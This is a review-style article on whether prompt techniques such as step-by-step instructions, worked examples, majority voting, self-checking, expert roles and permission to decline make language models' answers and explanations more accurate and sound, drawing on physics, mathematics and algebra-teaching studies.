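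In one world, a push determines an object's speed, whereas in real physics it determines the acceleration. Gemini put the real law back into its rules in four of five runs, although the observations contradicted it. However, none of the models' 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction of change with a ratio from real physics. A second world followed Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster. In each of these two worlds, 6 of 15 runs passed every required stage.

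No run passed in the third, Decay World, where every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second. The models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong ratio, most often because they treated energy as the quantity losing 1%.

In this world, a spring's swing shrinks by 1% per second, so a spring that starts by swinging 10 cm to each side swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. In real physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing. If the energy fell by 1% per second instead, the swing would shrink half as fast and still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. An explanation based on energy would therefore be wrong in this world, even though it would sound reasonable to anyone who had studied physics.

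Some of the wrong ratios may have come from bad rules rather than from failing to apply good ones. Only three of the 15 runs in Decay World passed both rule-writing stages. All three still failed at least one of their five predictions, which suggests that a model may not use the right rule even when it is in the prompt. Zhang ran each model only five times per world, so the comparison between models is weak.

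### When added knowledge should help or harm

Whether a domain concept statement helps should depend on what the model would have done without it.

Supplying a fact that the explanation needs and the model lacks should help, almost by definition, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. The large gains from DeepSeek-R1's statements may come partly from new facts, but they also come from having a stronger model choose what is relevant.

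The evidence better supports the explanation that a model has the knowledge but fails to recall it. Qwen improved when given statements whose content it mostly knew, and PaLM-2L improved after reciting laws from memory. This also explains why a model's own statements did not help it in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Those statements came from reasoning the model could already produce, whereas PaLM-2L had to name the law before it started to solve the problem.

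If a model has identified the right law but misapplies it, repeating the law should help little. The physics results are consistent with this, since adding formulas led to one more solved problem while adding checklists led to six. Most of PaLM-2L's remaining errors also came after it had stated suitable principles. In such cases, explaining when a rule applies may help more than stating the rule, though these studies did not test that directly.

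Giving a model knowledge that it already has and uses seems mostly harmless. The models' own statements changed accuracy on GPQA by about a point, down for Qwen and up for Llama. Very long lists may still distract a model, as Pang and colleagues report.

A statement is most likely to do harm when it conflicts with the problem. The free-fall definition is a plausible example, and so is any textbook section that a prompt forces the model to include in an unrelated answer. The 18 physics answers that became wrong with step-back prompting are weaker evidence, because almost any change of prompt will turn some right answers into wrong ones.

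A statement can also suit the task but conflict with the model's training, in which case the model may ignore it, as happened with the rule in Decay World. A teacher's convention about the order of steps creates a milder conflict, since ordinary algebra allows other orders. In the algebra experiment, GPT-3 followed one such convention and broke another. A teacher who adds a convention to a prompt should therefore test it on several equations where the usual method and the preferred one differ, because on other equations the model will appear to follow the convention even if it doesn't.

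## Telling the model how to reason, check or decline

Common prompt instructions such as "think step by step", "check your work" or "say so if you don't know" contain no facts about the subject, so they can only change how a model uses what it has already learned. Researchers have tested many of them, but nearly always by marking only the final answers, so most of the evidence on whether they make explanations sounder is indirect. The main exception is a 2024 study of mathematics hints in which people also read the working.

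### "Think step by step"

A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to the result within a few tokens. If it writes out steps first, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it continues, so one hard calculation becomes several easier ones. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined results from over 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic.

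However, the instruction now adds very little for models with built-in reasoning. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten collections of multiple-choice questions. In eight models without built-in reasoning, "Let me think step by step" raised accuracy by 4.41 percentage points over a prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer. In four models that reason before they answer, the paper reports that no technique changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Switching on built-in reasoning raised accuracy more, though the gain ranged from 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.74 for GPT-5.4.

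One technique had models write a background document about the question before answering, which is close to having a model write its own domain concept statements. Preet and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 2.95 points and that this effect was consistent across both groups of models. This seems to contradict the 0.51-point limit, unless they meant the limit to exclude this technique.

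Reasoning steps can still matter when a model gains little from being told to "think step by step", because it may already write them without being told. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at what models do when a prompt asks for the final answer alone. One question was which number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. Despite the prompt, a Qwen3 model explained the rule about reciprocals before correctly answering 3/2. When the researchers began the answer for the model and left no room for working, it wrote the whole calculation, 10 × 3/2, instead of just the multiplier.

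Models often write out their working even when asked for only the answer, which hides the benefit of written steps. Researchers tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode switched off. It wrote long replies to 79% of the requests for the answer alone. Telling it to reason step by step improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over replies to such requests, but by 16.0 points over replies that the researchers cut short. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", 29 smaller models still answered at length a third of the time.

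None of these studies checked whether the steps were sound. Ariel and colleagues had a language model look for reasoning steps in the long replies, but not for errors in them. The best evidence on soundness comes from the experts who found many shortcuts in solutions by GPT-5.2 and competing models. The prompt for those solutions had already asked for full, step-by-step reasoning, so asking for it doesn't guarantee a valid derivation.

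### Worked examples for models that already reason

In *Symbolic or Numerical?*, Dan, Cai and Wang (2025) tested whether worked examples still help reasoning models in physics. They used 193 textbook problems and two prompts. The zero-shot prompt's only instruction was to think step by step, and the few-shot prompt added three solved problems from the same field. Answers within 5% of the reference counted as correct.

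| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| R1-distill-LLaMA-70B | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 37.1% |

The two "distill" models are smaller models trained to imitate R1, and V3 is a chat model. Only R1 improved, yet the paper's abstract says few-shot prompting can still help "even for these highly sophisticated reasoning models".

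The most striking result in the paper is probably a mistake. The paper reports that the examples raised R1's accuracy in classical dynamics from 62.5% to 84.8% and lowered it in thermodynamics from 76.5% to 66.1%. There were 56 problems in classical dynamics and 66 in thermodynamics. No whole number of right answers out of 56 gives 84.8%, but 56 out of 66 does. No whole number out of 66 gives 66.1%, but 37 out of 56 does. The two few-shot figures were apparently swapped. If so, R1 improved in both fields, though it solved only two more problems than before in classical dynamics, and the averages stay the same.

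Dan and colleagues had people read some of the reasoning, but only to describe its style, such as whether a model rearranged the symbols before putting in numbers. The study therefore shows how examples affected answers, but not whether they made the explanations sounder.

Other tests of worked examples gave conflicting results. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that R1 and QwQ kept improving at mathematics as more examples were added to the prompt, while Llama 3.3, which has no reasoning training, got worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked examples made reasoning models, including distilled versions of R1, less accurate on hard mathematics and science questions. That fits the distilled models' losses in physics. But small Qwen3 models also gained from more examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, so size alone can't explain the pattern.

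Some of the apparent benefit of putting examples in the prompt came from how older tests were marked. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, noticed that a common marking program took the last number in a reply as the answer. Models that had seen no examples often put the answer in a box, where the program could miss it. Once the researchers corrected this, examples no longer helped the Qwen2.5 models, although they still helped older ones such as LLaMA2-7B. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5, so those models were evidently not learning mathematics from the examples.

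Examples can also reduce accuracy when they leave out the working. Ariel and colleagues gave models five school mathematics questions with bare answers before the real question. The models copied the pattern, so the share of long replies dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the researchers prevented the models from showing working both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points, so the harm came from the lost working. The demonstrations in the algebra experiment also went straight to the explanation. A newer model without built-in reasoning might do better if it solved the equation before explaining the step, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

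### Taking a vote

Since chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, one can ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. It works if the right answer keeps coming up while the mistakes vary.

Suppose each of five samples has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are right is

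10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

so voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. It can do even better if the wrong answers differ from one another, because two right answers then beat three different wrong ones.

The calculation fails if the samples tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, a model always solves 70% of the problems and always makes the same mistake on the other 30%. The vote is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single sample. In a milder case, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the problems and a 50% chance on the rest. The average is again 70%, but voting gives 99% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or about 75% overall. If a model is right 30% of the time on a problem and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting reduces its chance of being right to 16%.

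A model can give the same wrong answer to a problem repeatedly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On one set of competition problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning therefore makes the remaining errors harder to eliminate by majority vote.

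Reasoning also leaves fewer errors for a majority vote to correct. The share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out. On the same competition problems, taking eight samples instead of one cut the error rate by about a quarter, whether or not the models reasoned.

How much voting can help also depends on the subject, because voting can remove random errors but will confirm persistent ones. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates factual errors that persist however the prompt is worded from random errors that appear only some of the time. On questions about popular misconceptions, most errors persisted. On medical questions, many more were random, as if the models were guessing.

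### Voting on mathematics hints

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tried voting on explanations meant for learners. They gave textbook problems to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and used its worked solutions as hints. Six undergraduates who produced tutoring material checked the hints, failing any with a wrong answer, incorrect working or inappropriate language. For the voting, Pardos and Bhandari then generated ten solutions per problem and kept the most common answer.

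| Subject | Problems | Faulty hints | Faulty after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

These rates are out of date, since current models rarely fail at such problems, but the improvement is large. The 2% figures are averages over the six raters and amount to less than one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be around 10% even where the measured rate is 0%.

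The last two columns also measure different things. The first rate depends on both the answer and the working, while the rate after voting depends only on whether the most common answer was right. The difference may not matter much for this old model, because every hint that failed had both a wrong answer and wrong working, so checking the answers alone would have caught them all. But the faults that experts find in newer models' solutions often come with right answers, and voting on answers can't detect those.

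Adults who saw the hints improved by 17 percentage points on a short test, compared with about 2 points for those who saw none. But the researchers had removed the faulty hints beforehand, so this doesn't show how much people would learn from the unfiltered hints.

Explanations are harder to vote on than answers because two good ones rarely use the same words. For j - 6 = -9, ten samples might all give j = -3. Nine might explain that +6 is the opposite of -6, while one might give an invented rule that both sides must grow. The vote on the answer would be unanimous, but a program that showed the pupil one of the ten explanations at random would sometimes show the invented rule. To vote on the reasons, a person or program would first have to decide which explanations give the same reason.

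### Asking the model to check itself

A checking prompt has the model review its draft before it replies, or in a second message. This can work without outside information because checking is sometimes easier than solving. For example, putting j = -3 back into the equation confirms the answer, since -3 - 6 = -9, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

To find a bad reason in its own explanation, a model has to check what it wrote using the same knowledge that produced it. Preet and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-verification frequently failed to improve answers. Older models also often missed errors in solutions to problems they could solve, though current ones may be better.

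*New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tested six models that can process images on choosing physical experiments. Telling SmolVLM2, a small model, to check the remaining possibilities raised its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. But no change to the prompt helped all six models, and changes that helped one could harm another. This test also covered choices, not explanations.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable substitute for a check. Althoubi gave more weight to votes that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set clearly beat a plain majority vote. When one Qwen3 model gave its answer a high probability, this was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off and of a wrong answer with reasoning on.

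Asking about one claim at a time may be more promising. Models that made factual mistakes in long solutions often got the same fact right when asked about it separately. A user could therefore copy the sentence "both sides must grow when we add 6" from the explanation into a new conversation and ask whether it is always true. This gives the model no new facts, but it removes the draft that led to the false claim. The approach is reasonable to try, though the evidence for it comes from factual claims, not from a test of explanations.

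### Threats, rewards and expert roles

The penalty line in the algebra experiment could affect GPT-3 only as part of the text it was continuing. It might still have helped, because people write more carefully in some contexts than others, and a model imitates text from all of them.

Tests so far suggest that adding threats, rewards or emotional remarks to a prompt has little effect on performance. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Mistral 7B, a small model. When the prompt threatened a loss of money, the model rated its own motivation at 89 instead of 81 and wrote slightly longer replies, but its performance did not change significantly. Offering money made its performance slightly worse. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added angry, insecure, joyful or encouraging remarks to questions. Angry remarks barely changed accuracy, and the largest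 average change, from encouragement written by people, was 2.2%.

The penalty line alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the 15-point gain in the algebra experiment. These tests can't rule out that it did, because they used other models and tasks, and the line in the algebra prompt also specified what GPT-3 should not contradict. The line may have worked as an instruction to follow the list, regardless of the threat.

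Many prompts also give the model an expert role. In *ReasonLab*, telling a model to think step by step "as a reliability engineer" raised accuracy by 4.25 points, slightly less than the step-by-step instruction did without the role. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every expert role tested lowered scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and that short descriptions of the role lowered them less than long ones. On MT-Bench, which scores whole written replies, long descriptions raised the science and technology score by 0.60 but lowered the mathematics score by 0.10.

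A written reply may score higher because its tone is more professional. This is a risk for explanations, since readers already find it hard to tell a convincing explanation of a wrong answer from an explanation of a right one. A role can still help set the level of an explanation, which was presumably the purpose of the student role in the algebra experiment. Both prompts included that role, so it can't explain the difference between them.

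### Permission to say "I don't know"

An instruction such as "if you cannot justify this step, say so" makes the model more likely to decline. It doesn't supply a justification the model lacks, so it can make explanations sounder only by removing some of the bad ones.

In 2025, reasoning models were bad at declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, such as those with missing information or false premises. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. If that is right, giving a model permission to decline should help in these cases, because it already has the relevant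 information and only has to express it.

The best models have since improved, and GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved any of the false statements it was asked to prove. Developers have therefore at least partly fixed the weakness seen in the 2025 results, although weaker models still have it.

In the trivia test with two small models, permission to decline did little to reduce errors that rewording the question could correct. Faulty reasons in school algebra are probably errors of this kind. A model that writes "both sides must grow" can usually produce the correct reason too, so it has no need to decline. Permission should be more useful for research problems, where the model may have no derivation, although the strictest of the prompts against shortcuts also prevented some good solutions. Asking for partial answers also helps, because a model that can identify the right formula but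 not derive it can then mark which part it has derived and which it is only recalling, instead of refusing the whole question.

### What wording can still change

Ansari and colleagues conclude that leading models now solve a broad range of well-defined physics problems almost perfectly. A better prompt can therefore do little to improve their answers to textbook-style problems.

The advice to users has changed accordingly. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) recommends plain prompts for reasoning models because step-by-step instructions may hinder them. It quotes OpenAI's comparison of such a model to a senior colleague who needs only a goal, and suggests adding examples only when the output must meet more complex requirements.

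Model families have changed in different ways. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer versions of three families on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made it worse, but Qwen2.5 still gained a lot from examples. It also benefited from a prompt that included wrong explanations, labelled as wrong, next to the right ones. All these models are now old, and the automatic tests checked only whether the code worked. The safest conclusion is that a prompt that helped one model needs to be tested again on the next.

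Such a test should include the explanations. The algebra teachers read explanations from both prompts, but only from GPT-3, which is now obsolete. The experts who found shortcuts in 2026 models' solutions didn't read the replies to the stricter prompts. No study seems to have had experts read a current model's explanations with and without "think step by step", a request to check, or permission to decline. A teacher can run a small version with ten equations and two prompts, as long as the reader doesn't know which prompt produced each explanation.
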